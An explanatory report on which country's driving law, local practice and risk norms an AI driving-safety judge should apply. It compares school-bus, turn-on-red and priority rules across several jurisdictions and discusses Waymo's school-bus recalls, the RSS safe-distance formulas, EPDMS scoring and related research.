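# Whose driving norms an AI safety judge applies in different countries

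## What a driving safety judge is and how road norms differ by country

A driving safety judge is a computer model that scores how well a vehicle drove. Companies that build automated vehicles record far more driving than people can watch, and vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text and can answer questions about a picture or video, now review some of it. Each score depends on a standard of good driving, but countries differ in their traffic laws, driving habits, and how much danger people accept on an ordinary trip. A judge that applied one country's standard everywhere would mark some careful, lawful driving as a fault and miss some illegal driving.

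### One stopped bus, four rules

A school bus has stopped on a two-way street to let children off, and its red warning lights are flashing. A driver coming from the other direction has to decide whether to go past.

Section 545.066 of the Texas Legislature's *Transportation Code* requires drivers coming from either direction to stop for a school bus with its lights flashing. They must wait until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals them to proceed, or the lights go out. A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. On a highway with separate roadways, drivers need not stop for a bus on the other roadway. The roadways count as separate only if they are divided by a strip on which vehicles may not drive, a physical barrier, or another dividing section built to impede traffic. A left-turn lane down the middle does not count as a divider.

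New York has no exception like the one in Texas for roads with a raised median. Section 1174 of the state's vehicle and traffic law, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. Vehicle & Traffic Law Section 1174*, also covers drivers from either direction. Schenectady Schools' *School Bus Stop Law for Motorists* tells local drivers that they must stop even for a bus on the far side of a divided highway. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2025), a bill from October of that year, would exempt oncoming drivers on roads with at least four lanes and a physical barrier between the two directions.

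German law lets the car go past, slowly. Section 20 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung* (2013), the national road traffic regulations, works in steps:

- While a marked school bus is approaching a stop with its hazard lights on, nobody may overtake it.
- Once it has stopped with the hazard lights still on, traffic may pass only at walking pace, and far enough away to rule out any danger to passengers. Oncoming cars on the same carriageway have to slow to walking pace too.
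- If the bus has stopped without hazard lights, drivers in both directions may pass with care. Anyone who passes on the right while passengers are getting on or off must still drop to walking pace.

In every case a driver who cannot pass without endangering or obstructing the passengers has to wait.

Britain's rule is looser still. Under Rule 209 of the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road in England, Scotland and Wales, drivers should pass a stationary bus showing a "School Bus" sign carefully and slowly, because children may be getting on or off. The Code uses the word "must" only for legal duties, and this rule does not use it. Ignoring the rule is not in itself an offence, but a court may consider it when deciding whether the driving was careless.

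Suppose the car passes the bus at 6 km/h, two metres away from it, with no child in the road. On an undivided street, this is an offence in Dallas and Albany, lawful in Munich and good practice in Leeds. If the street has a raised median, passing becomes lawful in Dallas but remains an offence in Albany. A judge needs to know the location to get these cases right, and in the United States that means knowing the state as well as the country.

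School buses also look different from country to country. American school buses have red lights and a folding stop arm, while the German rules rely on ordinary hazard lights. Under section 16, a bus driver has to switch these on only at stops where the local traffic authority has ordered it. A judge that has learned to look for a yellow bus with red lights might not recognize when a German bus requires other drivers to slow to walking pace, and so might judge them too leniently.

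Mistakes in the two directions are not equally serious. A car that follows the New York rule in Germany holds up traffic and surprises the driver behind it, whereas a car that follows the German rule in New York breaks a law meant to protect children crossing the road. The judge still should not simply apply the strictest rule everywhere, because strict rules do not always call for the same behavior. German drivers must also let school buses pull out from marked stops, and they may not obstruct traffic by driving too slowly without good reason.

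### What a pretrained judge does

A pretrained judge is a model, already trained on broad data, that someone uses to score another system's conduct as safe, lawful or reasonable. It may not have been trained specifically on traffic codes. Its standards for good driving come from its training data, which might include dashcam clips, driving manuals, news reports and arguments about who had right of way. If most of that material came from one country, the judge might apply that country's norms when the prompt names no country, or even when the prompt names another. Either tendency counts here as a home-country default.

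The judge usually receives a short clip or a few still frames, sometimes with an overhead drawing of the vehicle's path or written speeds and distances. A text prompt asks the question. The prompt may name the jurisdiction (the territory whose traffic law applies). It may also include the text of the relevant rule, in which case it is called a rule-given prompt. If it does neither, the judge has only the clues in the images, such as number plates, signs and road markings.

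A judge's verdict on a piece of driving can be a score, a yes or no, or a preference between two trajectories, which are paths the vehicle might have taken. A verdict can be wrong even when the judge applies the right norm, because the model may have misread the scene. Ma, Xiao and Jiang (2026), in *GEODRIVE-BENCH*, used a vision-language model to help write multiple-choice questions about driving in six countries, and gave it the country, the local rules and the positions of objects in the picture. When they had the drafts checked, the most common fault was a misjudged traffic light or signal, at 42% of the failures, followed by misidentified road signs, at 18%. The model was writing questions rather than scoring driving, but a judge has to read the same lights and signs.

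Verdicts have three main uses. One is grading, in which the judge scores a large batch of recorded or simulated drives and the developer compares software versions by their total scores. Defaulting to home-country norms distorts the ranking. A version that correctly creeps past stopped buses in Germany could rank below one that stops behind them.

When the judge's verdict is used as a reward in training, it changes the driving model itself. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model to collect more reward, so the car learns to drive in the ways the judge scores highly. If stopping for the bus gets a 1 and passing at walking pace gets a 0, a car in training for Munich will learn to stop without anyone having decided that it should.

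The last use is monitoring on the road, where the judge assesses live driving and its verdict triggers an alert, a call to a human helper or a stop. There is little time to correct a mistake, and staff who get frequent false alarms about lawful manoeuvres may start to ignore the warnings.

### Law, local practice and risk norms

"Did the car drive properly?" can mean three things, and a prompt for only a safety score doesn't specify which one the model should judge.

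The law is the set of traffic rules in force in a jurisdiction, which may be a country, a state or a city. Local practice is what drivers and pedestrians in a place usually do and expect of one another, whether or not it matches the law. A risk norm is how much danger a society accepts in ordinary driving, such as how small a gap counts as safe.

An incident in Austin, Texas, shows how driving practice can differ from the law. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a school bus that stopped on East Oltorf Street just before 8 a.m. on January 12, 2026, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. A driverless Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it, and a fourth passed in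 the opposite direction. The Waymo car eventually drove on too, and the car behind it followed. In total, six vehicles broke the same law during that stop, and five of them were ordinary passenger vehicles.

One stop is weak evidence of how most drivers in Austin behave. Stop-arm cameras exist to catch vehicles that fail to stop, so their footage alone cannot show what share of drivers comply. Still, a judge that had learned what is normal from a lot of traffic video, and saw five human drivers go past, might well make the mistake of rating the sixth as ordinary.

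Drivers can also give a signal a meaning that it doesn't have in the official rules. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone else go first, although under the Highway Code they should flash only to show that they are there. German law leaves more room for such exchanges. Under section 11 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's regulations, a driver who has priority must give it up when the situation requires, and the other driver may rely on that only once the two have reached an understanding. The regulations do not list which gestures count as an understanding, so a safety judge would have to get them from local practice, even if its only task were to apply the law.

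Risk norms are easiest to see where laws state them as numbers. In Germany, a motor vehicle overtaking a pedestrian or cyclist must leave at least 1.5 metres in built-up areas and 2 metres elsewhere. Many US states set the minimum for passing a cyclist at three feet, about 0.9 metres. The same 1.2-metre pass would meet the minimum in those states but break the German rule.

More often the law gives no number. German drivers have to approach a pedestrian crossing at "moderate speed" and pass a school bus at "walking pace", but the regulations define neither in kilometres per hour. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and the choice affects safety. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 2.2 metres to stop from 7 km/h, about 5.4 metres from 15 km/h, and nearly 28 metres from 50 km/h. If a child steps out from behind the bus four metres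 ahead, a car doing 7 km/h stops in time, but one doing 15 km/h does not. A judge that returns a score of 8 out of 10 for "walking pace" has applied some threshold, even though the prompt doesn't give one.

The three standards also get mixed up in test data. Ma and colleagues kept a type of traffic situation for their benchmark if countries differed in whether a manoeuvre is legal, in how strictly police enforce a rule and how far people comply, or in road infrastructure. They then recorded one expected action for each situation in each country. This is reasonable if the aim is to catch every kind of difference between countries, but the expected action could rest on the law in one question and on habit in the next, and a model might lose marks for applying the other standard.

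### Four more rules in five places

School buses are an unusual case because most traffic doesn't involve them, while the rules in the table below come up on almost every city drive. "Turn on red" means a right turn where traffic keeps right and a left turn where it keeps left.

| Place | Side of the road | Near-side turn on red | Pedestrians at an unsignalled crossing | Unmarked junction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
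| Texas | Right | Yes, after a full stop, unless a sign forbids it | Driver stops for a pedestrian who is on the car's half of the road or dangerously close to it | Yield to the right, with several exceptions |
| Germany | Right | Only beside a green-arrow plate, after a full stop | Driver lets anyone cross who clearly wants to | Yield to the right |
| Mainland China | Right | Yes, if the turn obstructs nobody who has the green | Driver slows down, and stops for a pedestrian on the crossing | Stop and look, then yield to the right |
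| Great Britain | Left | Only on a lit green arrow | Driver must give way to a pedestrian on a zebra crossing, and should to one who is waiting | Nobody has priority |
| Japan | Left | Only on a green arrow or where a sign allows it | Driver stops for a pedestrian who is crossing or about to cross | Yield to the left, unless the other road is wider or has priority |

The rules for turning right on red vary even within the United States. In New York City, unlike most of the country, drivers may turn right on red only where a sign allows it. A safety judge that applied the usual American rule in Manhattan would wrongly approve turns at intersections without such a sign.

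Research on driving models often uses this rule as an example, but the comparison is easy to set up badly. Ma and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with the right turn on red, which they describe as generally prohibited in Japan, the United Kingdom and Singapore and usually permitted in China and the United States. That is accurate, but the manoeuvre differs between the two groups of countries. Where traffic keeps right, a right turn follows the kerb into the nearest lane, and the driver has to watch for people on the crossing and cars from the left. Where traffic keeps left, a right turn crosses the oncoming lanes, so its American equivalent is a left turn on red, which Texas law allows only from one one-way street into another.

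A model could classify a right turn on red in London as wrong without using British law on red lights, just by detecting that the car is about to cross oncoming traffic. Where traffic drives on the left, the equivalent manoeuvre is a left turn on red. Britain and Japan forbid that too unless an arrow or a sign permits it, and Singapore allows it at junctions with a sign permitting it. Asking about left turns instead still shows a contrast between the countries, though a weaker one, and tests knowledge of the rule.

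Countries differ on when a driver must give way at a pedestrian crossing. In Germany and Japan, the duty begins while the pedestrian is still on the pavement, as soon as they clearly intend to cross. In Texas, it begins when the pedestrian is in the roadway and either on the car's half or close enough to it to be in danger. Britain legally requires drivers to give way to people on the crossing and advises them to give way to people waiting. If a car keeps a steady speed past a woman standing at the kerb and looking across, a judge applying German or Japanese law should fault it, but a judge applying the Texas statute should not. Drivers' actual behaviour is a separate matter, and in roadside surveys the share who stop varies greatly from place to place.

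Texas and Germany often give the same driver priority at unmarked junctions, but their rules differ at T-junctions. In Germany, the driver coming from the right has priority at both crossroads and T-junctions, except when coming from a field or forest track. A driver on the through road therefore has to give way to a car emerging from a side street on the right, unless signs indicate otherwise. In Texas, section 545.151 requires the driver on the street that ends at the junction to stop and yield. Drivers on unpaved roads must also yield to traffic on paved ones, and drivers on small streets must yield to traffic on divided highways and roads with three or more marked lanes. "Yield to the right" is a fair summary of either law, but a safety judge that applied only that summary would blame the wrong driver at a Texas T-junction when the side street was on the through driver's right.

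Germany and China provide another such case. Both countries drive on the right and give way to the right, but their rules differ when two cars approach a junction from opposite directions and want to turn into the same street. German law requires the left-turning car to wait, while China's implementing regulations for its Road Traffic Safety Law require the right-turning car to wait if the junction has no signals or signs.

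These are divergent scenes, in which two jurisdictions require or permit different actions. Only they can reveal a home-country default, because a judge that applies the wrong country's rules will still get the right answer wherever the rules agree. They are also harder to find than the table suggests. Ma and colleagues began with about 17,000 candidate questions and swapped in other countries' rules to see whether the answer changed. After that check and basic quality filtering, about 5,800 remained.

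### What the 1968 Vienna Convention settles

Much of the agreement between national road rules comes from a United Nations treaty, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. States that join it agree to keep their rules of the road in line, in substance, with the treaty's. They may add other rules that do not conflict with it.

The Convention requires traffic to keep to the same side on all roads in a state, apart from certain transit roads, but each state chooses the side. It also requires drivers at unmarked junctions to give way to vehicles from the right where traffic keeps right. Under its rules for crossings without signals, drivers must approach slowly enough not to endanger anyone using or about to use the crossing, and stop for them if necessary.

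The treaty also lets countries that drive on the left set their own priority rules at junctions, and Britain, which ratified it in 2018, gives nobody priority. Speed limits are left to each country. For following distance, the treaty requires only enough room to avoid a collision if the vehicle in front suddenly slows or stops, and the general German rule is nearly the same. Neither gives a figure in metres or seconds for an ordinary car. A risk norm therefore has to determine the distance, and two countries can both comply with the treaty while their drivers keep very different gaps.

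The Convention also binds only its parties. Germany and Britain are parties, but the other three places in the table, the United States, China and Japan, are not. American traffic law is mostly state law, so Texas and New York can have different rules about medians.

An amendment in force since 2022 extends the Convention to automated driving. The Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and the new Article 34 bis allows an automated driving system to satisfy that requirement if it complies with domestic technical regulations and legislation on its operation. This applies only within the territory of the country whose rules the system meets. The Convention therefore gives a driving safety judge a rough set of common rules, but not a complete code that could replace national law.

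### Waymo and the school buses

A driving system can know which country it is in and still drive badly there. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, developed its cars in the United States, yet they repeatedly passed stopped school buses there during the 2025–26 school year.

In October 2025, after media reports of an incident in Georgia, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). On December 10, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles and explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software included features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, which for Waymo included public buses and school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted the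 behavior of other road users. After that, when a car had correctly stopped for a school bus, the software would sometimes treat the car as blocking the bus and make it drive on to clear the road.

The Waymo car had one rule about stopping for school buses and another about not impeding them, and it prioritized the wrong one. In the first known case, on September 22, it slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus before the stop arm retracted. Waymo reported 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

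Waymo corrected the software in all affected cars between November 5 and November 17, before it filed the recall. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The Austin school district replied that it had seen five more incidents in November after the update, and wanted Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Tanya Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about a letter that listed 19 incidents that violated Texas law and Austin's city code.

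Waymo and the school district applied different standards, so both could have had their facts right. Waymo judged its cars against local practice by comparing them with human drivers, who did not set a high standard on East Oltorf Street. The district held the cars to the statute, which applies no matter how many other people break it.

The January incident in Austin came about two months after the fix and seems to have had a different cause. The NTSB found that the car stopped and sent a remote human helper in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still out. The street had a left-turn lane in the middle and no barrier, so the exception for separate roadways did not apply. The helper's task was close to that of a monitoring judge, which would take a picture and a short question and return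 a one-word verdict that sends the car on or holds it back.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether a recall worked. According to the NHTSA record, most of the incidents reported during the first investigation occurred after the remedy date of November 17, 2025. The regulator wants to know whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, states that 2,895 vehicles were under review and that Atlanta public schools had recorded six violations, in addition to Austin's 19. It also describes an Austin case in which the car started moving again while a student was crossing.

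Besides having trouble with school buses, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the lane and hand-signal failures led Waymo to recall all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles at the end of November.

Waymo's system drives cars and does not judge them, so none of this measures how a pretrained judge would behave, but it does bear on how to interpret a judge's mistakes. If a VLM gets 30% of German school-bus scenes wrong but only 5% of Texas ones, that looks like a home-country default. It looks much less like one if the model also gets 28% of the Texas scenes wrong, since it may just be bad at scenes with school buses. The kind of mistake matters too. A judge that faults German drivers for passing a school bus at walking pace is following the American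 rule, whereas one that approves of passing at 50 km/h is wrong under both countries' rules.

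## The case for one standard of safety everywhere

A car braking from 50 km/h on dry asphalt needs the same distance to stop in Munich as in Dallas, and a child it hits suffers the same injuries. If a safety judge only had to measure how close a vehicle came to hurting someone, it would not need to know which country the vehicle was in. It also could not default to its home country's norms, since it would not apply any country's norms.

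The moral argument for a single standard is that pedestrians have as much to lose in a city where drivers squeeze past them as in one where drivers stop for them. A judge that accepted smaller gaps between cars and pedestrians in the first city would protect people there less. A single standard is also convenient, because a developer who tests cars in six countries can compare the scores directly, and nobody has to work out which country's rules apply.

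Geometric verdicts are also easy to check. A geometric check uses the positions, speeds and outlines of vehicles to compute whether they overlap, or how soon they would. Anyone who runs the same code on the same numbers gets the same verdict and can see which measurement decided it, whereas a pretrained judge may change its score when somebody rewords the prompt.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

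The best-known standard of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. By their figures, human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once in a million hours. Showing that a car is a thousand times safer would take some 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after even a one-line change to the car's planning code.

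RSS starts from the duty of care, the principle in tort law that people must take reasonable care when their acts could harm others, and turns it into formulas. The simplest covers one car following another. The rear car must keep a gap long enough to avoid a crash even if the front car brakes hard and the rear car is speeding up when that happens. The minimum gap d is:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

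- v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the response time, the delay before the rear car starts to brake.
- a is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that delay.
- b is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then. The last term is the front car's braking distance, which is subtracted because the front car keeps moving forward as it stops. A negative result counts as zero.

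The table gives the formula's results for two choices of response time and own braking, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a at 2 m/s², and B at 8 m/s².

| | ρ = 1 s, b = 4 m/s² | ρ = 0.5 s, b = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before braking | 21 m | 10.25 m |
| Speed when braking starts | 22 m/s | 21 m/s |
| Rear car's braking distance | 60.5 m | 36.75 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 25 m | 25 m |
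| Minimum gap | 56.5 m | 22 m |

RSS classes a gap below the minimum as dangerous and requires the rear car to respond. The car may accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The gap was just long enough for this response when the danger began, so the cars cannot collide. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes safe again, so the proof covers a drive of any length. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and motion, to prove the absence of collisions between following cars.

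RSS has similar rules for sideways gaps, junctions, pedestrians and places the car cannot see into. *Vision Zero* (2019) argues that crashes caused by bad decisions could disappear if every road user followed these rules. Engineers still build on RSS, for example in *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026).

### EPDMS, a score made of rules

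RSS classes a situation as safe or dangerous. Developers who compare driving models usually want a number for the whole manoeuvre, and many use the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS), as *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) did in November. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) made it the metric of NAVSIM v2, a public benchmark. The driving model under test receives camera images and a command such as "left", and returns the path it would take over the next four seconds. Code then moves a simulated car along that path and runs nine checks, without using a VLM.

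The limits below come from Cao and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025). Those for checks kept from the first version of NAVSIM come from Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (2024).

| Check | What costs the car marks | Role in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A crash that is the car's fault; half marks for one crash with an object such as a traffic cone | Multiplier |
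| Drivable area | Any corner of the car leaves the lanes, junctions and parking areas | Multiplier |
| Driving direction | 2 m or more in oncoming lanes within one second; no marks from 6 m | Multiplier |
| Traffic lights | Any corner enters a zone that a red light closes | Multiplier |
| Time to collision | The car comes within 0.9 seconds of hitting something at its current speed and heading | Weight 5 |
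| Progress | The car covers less ground than a reference planner could safely cover | Weight 5 |
| Lane keeping | The car stays over 0.5 m off the lane's centre for more than 2 seconds | Weight 2 |
| Comfort | The ride exceeds limits based on human driving | Weight 2 |
| Comfort between plans | The new plan differs sharply from the one before it | Weight 2 |

The score is the weighted average of the last five checks, multiplied by each of the first four. For example, a car might pass the first four checks, avoid near-collisions, make 80% of the possible progress, fail lane keeping and ride smoothly. It would score (5 + 4 + 0 + 2 + 2) / 16, or about 0.81. If one corner of the car had entered a red-light zone, the score would be 0.

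Cao and colleagues tested a shorter version of the score on 83 planners, using a two-stage procedure that adds artificial views of where the car might end up. The results accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores from a longer simulation in which the planner keeps reacting to traffic, compared with 70% for the best earlier method. The researchers do not claim that the score predicts safety on real roads.

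Repeating a result takes some care even with open code. Cao and colleagues warn that a newer version of numpy, a common numerical library, can change the results, and *DriveFuture* (2026) separately reports scores from before and after a fix to the evaluation code. But an outsider can trace these faults. The Autoware Foundation, which supports open-source driving software, publishes its own definition of each part of the score. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026), whose VLM judge draws on the EPDMS rules, describes such metrics as transparent and reproducible but unable to take context into account.

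### Does a geometric verdict have to be learned?

In a benchmark, the code has an exact map of every vehicle and can compute collisions directly. A car on the road has only its sensors, so developers often train a network to predict the safety score from images and a proposed path. Yu, Parikh and colleagues (2026), in *DriveReferee*, objected that this makes the network learn at once where everything is and what counts as a collision, which people already know how to compute.

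A network learns only to draw a map of the drivable ground and the spaces other vehicles occupy now and will occupy over the next few seconds. Fixed code, called the referee, then checks at each step along the car's path whether the car's centre or any of its four corners is outside the drivable area or inside another vehicle.

The main experiment covered 12,146 NAVSIM scenes. In each scene, every method had the same two paths from one driving model and could keep the first or switch to the second. The referee raised the average EPDMS by 0.30 points on a 100-point scale, and the two best learned verifiers raised it by 0.23 and 0.26. Choosing at random, or always preferring the smoother or more cautious path, made almost no difference.

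Yu and colleagues then gave a learned verifier the same predicted map as the referee and trained it on 66,385 labelled examples. It still did no better than the referee, with a difference of −0.01 points (95% confidence interval −0.15 to +0.14). The referee was more useful in training, where its choices between good and bad paths improved the driving model by 0.92 points. The full system scored 91.56 on EPDMS, up from 90.69.

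A formula can replace a trained network for checking collisions and drivable area. The same-map test does not show whether it would beat a pretrained judge, because the learned verifier in that test was a small network of 4.15 million parameters, trained only for this task. The experiment also measured success with EPDMS, which includes the two checks that the referee computes. It could therefore show that the referee reproduces a geometric standard well, but not that the standard is the right one.

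The referee also missed many violations. In scenes where the driving model had failed a safety check, the referee agreed with the official evaluator on 91.0% of decisions. Even with a correct map, it missed about 37% of departures from the drivable area and 21% of collisions. Yu and colleagues left out lane direction and traffic lights, which they say need more information about the scene.

### The risk norm inside the formula

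A car 30 m behind another at 20 m/s is dangerous under the first set of RSS values in the table above and safe under the second. Some of that difference could come from the car itself, since a computer may react faster and brake more effectively than a person. The rest depends on what the rear car should guard against.

The clearest example is B, the hardest the front car can brake, which has to be assumed because the rear car cannot determine it. With the other values from the first column, lowering B from 8 to 6 m/s² shortens the required gap from 56.5 m to about 48 m, and raising it to 10 m/s² lengthens the gap to 61.5 m. If the front car could stop instantly, the required gap would be 81.5 m.

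Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that last assumption because traffic could not flow normally under it, and they want regulators to settle on reasonable values. They also write that the meaning of being careful "must follow societal norms". Regulators who choose these values by weighing caution against traffic flow are setting a risk norm, and two countries could choose differently. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, likewise says that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

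A single standard can still require different numbers in different driving conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that varying and uncertain conditions make it hard to guarantee safety with the RSS equations. A judge could demand a longer gap on ice in Norway than on a dry road in Spain and still be applying one standard. But it would be applying a different standard to one country if it accepted shorter gaps on equally dry roads there merely because local drivers are used to them.

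Physical standards can also contradict each other. Time to collision, in its usual form, assumes that both cars keep their current speeds, so a car 10 m behind another at the same speed passes because it would never hit the car in front. The same car fails RSS under both sets of values, because RSS accounts for the front car braking.

The best evidence of a national risk norm would be a study that fitted RSS to drivers in several countries by the same method. The available work is more local than that:

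- *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) fitted the parameters by optimization and evaluated the result on everyday driving in Los Angeles.
- *Performance and Safety Evaluation of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Freeway Car-Following Scenarios* (2021) tried RSS on 6,146 episodes from Shanghai freeways, 223 of them safety-critical.
- *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, also based on Shanghai driving, describes RSS as overly conservative and modifies the safe distance to make it less so.

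These studies had different aims and methods, so their results cannot show that drivers in Shanghai accept more risk than drivers in Los Angeles. *Calibrating Car-Following Models on Urban Expressways for Chinese Drivers* compares Shanghai drivers with American ones, but its models predict how people follow the car ahead, whereas RSS sets the gap they should keep. Even the best of its five models had a validation error of 24% for the Chinese drivers, which suggests a modest difference between countries would be hard to detect. The claim that RSS contains a risk norm rests on how the formula works, and nobody has shown how much that norm varies between countries.

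Fitting the parameters to local drivers could lead a judge to measure local practice instead of safety. *A Driving Risk Surrogate and Its Application in Car-Following Scenario at Expressway* (2022) used data from Nanjing so that its measure of risk would match Chinese driving habits. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts traffic movements, infers acceleration and braking limits for RSS from how surrounding vehicles have moved. A judge that took its limits from such data could rate close following as safe wherever most people follow closely.

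A filter lets local practice affect EPDMS scores. If the human driver who recorded a scene got zero on a check, Cao and colleagues give the model under test full marks for that check. They had good reasons for this. In one scene, a truck hid a green light and the data wrongly listed it as red, so the human driver appeared to have run a red light. But they acknowledge that human driving is not always a gold standard for safety. If the driver really had run a red light, the model would still get full marks on that check for doing the same.

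### Who has to yield, and may the car pass the bus?

RSS cannot determine from positions and speeds who should give way at a junction, so somebody has to enter which route has priority. A car without priority is then safe if it can still stop before entering the other car's route, and the car with priority can drive normally.

At a T-junction with no signs, where a side street joins from the through driver's right, the through driver has priority in Texas and the side-street driver has priority in Germany. RSS would apply the same equations to the same positions and speeds in both places, but which car it required to brake would depend on the local priority law.

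EPDMS already contains a traffic rule. Its definition of a red-light violation makes no exception for a right turn after a full stop. In Dallas, a lawful right turn on red could reduce the score to zero, unless the recorded driver had made the same turn and triggered the filter. A developer who thought EPDMS measured only physics might not notice that it was stricter than Texas law.

Stopped school buses reveal the opposite gap, because none of the nine checks covers them. Suppose a car in Albany has stopped for an oncoming school bus, as New York law requires, and the reference planner would have driven on. If the car stays stopped, it gets nothing for progress and scores at most 11/16, or about 0.69, but it can score 1 if it illegally drives past without coming close to anyone. If the recorded human driver also made no progress, the filter would give both choices full marks for progress,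 and the illegal pass could tie with the lawful stop. In neither case would training a driving model on this score favor waiting for the bus.

### Keeping safety and legality apart

Someone who favours a single standard can accept all of this and reply that geometry was never meant to settle legal questions. The judge could return two verdicts, one on physical risk and one on legality. If a car crept past a stopped school bus with no child in the road, the verdict on physical risk would be the same in Albany and Munich, but the judge would find that the car had broken the law only in Albany.

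Separate verdicts on safety and legality carry more information than a single score. A single low score for the pass in Albany could mean that the car nearly hit a child or that it broke a rule without endangering anyone, and an engineer would fix those faults differently. Separate verdicts would also stop a lawful pass in Munich from counting as dangerous just because New York forbids it. *Algorithmic Ethics* makes a similar distinction by leaving general traffic law out of its account of RSS.

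The separation is harder to maintain when the law affects what other people will do. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red crossing signal while a car approaches on green. The car has priority, so RSS lets it assume the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, and it can keep a normal speed. On a typical residential street the pedestrian has priority, and the car has to be ready for them to step out. The speed that counts as safe therefore depends partly on who has to yield.

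A child getting off a bus might cross without waiting for a gap in Albany, where the law makes traffic stop in both directions, but be more likely to wait and look in Munich, where cars may pass slowly. If so, passing the bus at 15 km/h would be riskier in Albany, and a judge would need to know the local rule to estimate the danger correctly, even if it assessed legality separately.

An AI judge could still make some findings without knowing which country the car was in, such as whether the car hit anything, how close it came and how fast it was going. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) also requires a driver who can avoid a crash without causing another to do so, regardless of who has priority. For example, a green light does not entitle a driver to hit a car that is stuck in the junction. The judge could apply that duty in every country, but it would need a local rule to decide which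 driver should have waited.

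## The case for judging by the law of the place

Drivers must follow the traffic law of the place they are in. A visitor from Texas who turns right on red in Manhattan, at a junction with no sign permitting it, commits an offence even though the turn is legal at home. Supporters of judging by the law of the place want a safety judge to apply the same rule to automated vehicles.

The best reason to judge an automated car by local law is that other people on the road plan around that law. A driver on a through road in Texas carries on past a side street because anyone coming out of it has to wait. An automated car that followed a different rule, however sensible, would surprise that driver. Using local law also spares developers a decision they have little right to make. Choosing how long a car should hold up traffic for a pedestrian means weighing one group's safety against another's time,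 and legislatures have already done that in public.

Cars that avoid collisions can still break traffic laws. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) monitored 20 automated driving systems at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic, and an onboard monitor compared their paths with requirements that a language model had derived from Chinese traffic law. More than half of the systems failed to yield properly to someone with priority, such as an emergency vehicle or a pedestrian on a marked crossing, and 85% crossed lane markings illegally, for instance by driving over a double solid yellow line. The researchers designed the 15 test scenarios to provoke violations, so these are not rates for ordinary traffic. But a judge that measured only distances to other road users would miss a car crossing a double yellow line with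 no one nearby.

The law does not settle every case. It may require "moderate speed" without giving a figure, and a driver sometimes has good reason to break a rule, as when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way round is over a solid line. Jian and colleagues accept that future systems will need room for justified exceptions. A defender of the legal standard can reply that courts already deal with such cases, and that an AI judge could be given their rulings as well as the statutes.

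Supporters disagree about how to give the model the law. Some would include the text in the prompt each time the model judges a scene. Others would train the model on the rules beforehand, so that it needs only the scene.

### Finding the right passage

A driving manual is long, and irrelevant passages can make a model's answer worse. A system that supplies the law therefore has to pick out the few rules that bear on the scene. In 2024, Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, introduced an early system of this kind, LLaDA. It rewrites a driving plan to suit local rules and does not score driving. It works in four steps:

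1. A person or another model describes the plan, the scene and anything unexpected in words, and the system loads the local driver's handbook.
2. GPT-4, a language model, receives a prompt that states where the driver got a licence and where the driver is now. It picks out one or two short phrases, such as "go straight" and "honk".
3. Ordinary code searches the handbook and keeps every paragraph that contains one of the phrases.
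4. GPT-4 reads those paragraphs and writes a new instruction of fewer than 20 words.

In the main example, a driver with a California licence plans to turn right at a red light in New York City and hears someone honk. LLaDA's instruction is to wait for the green light.

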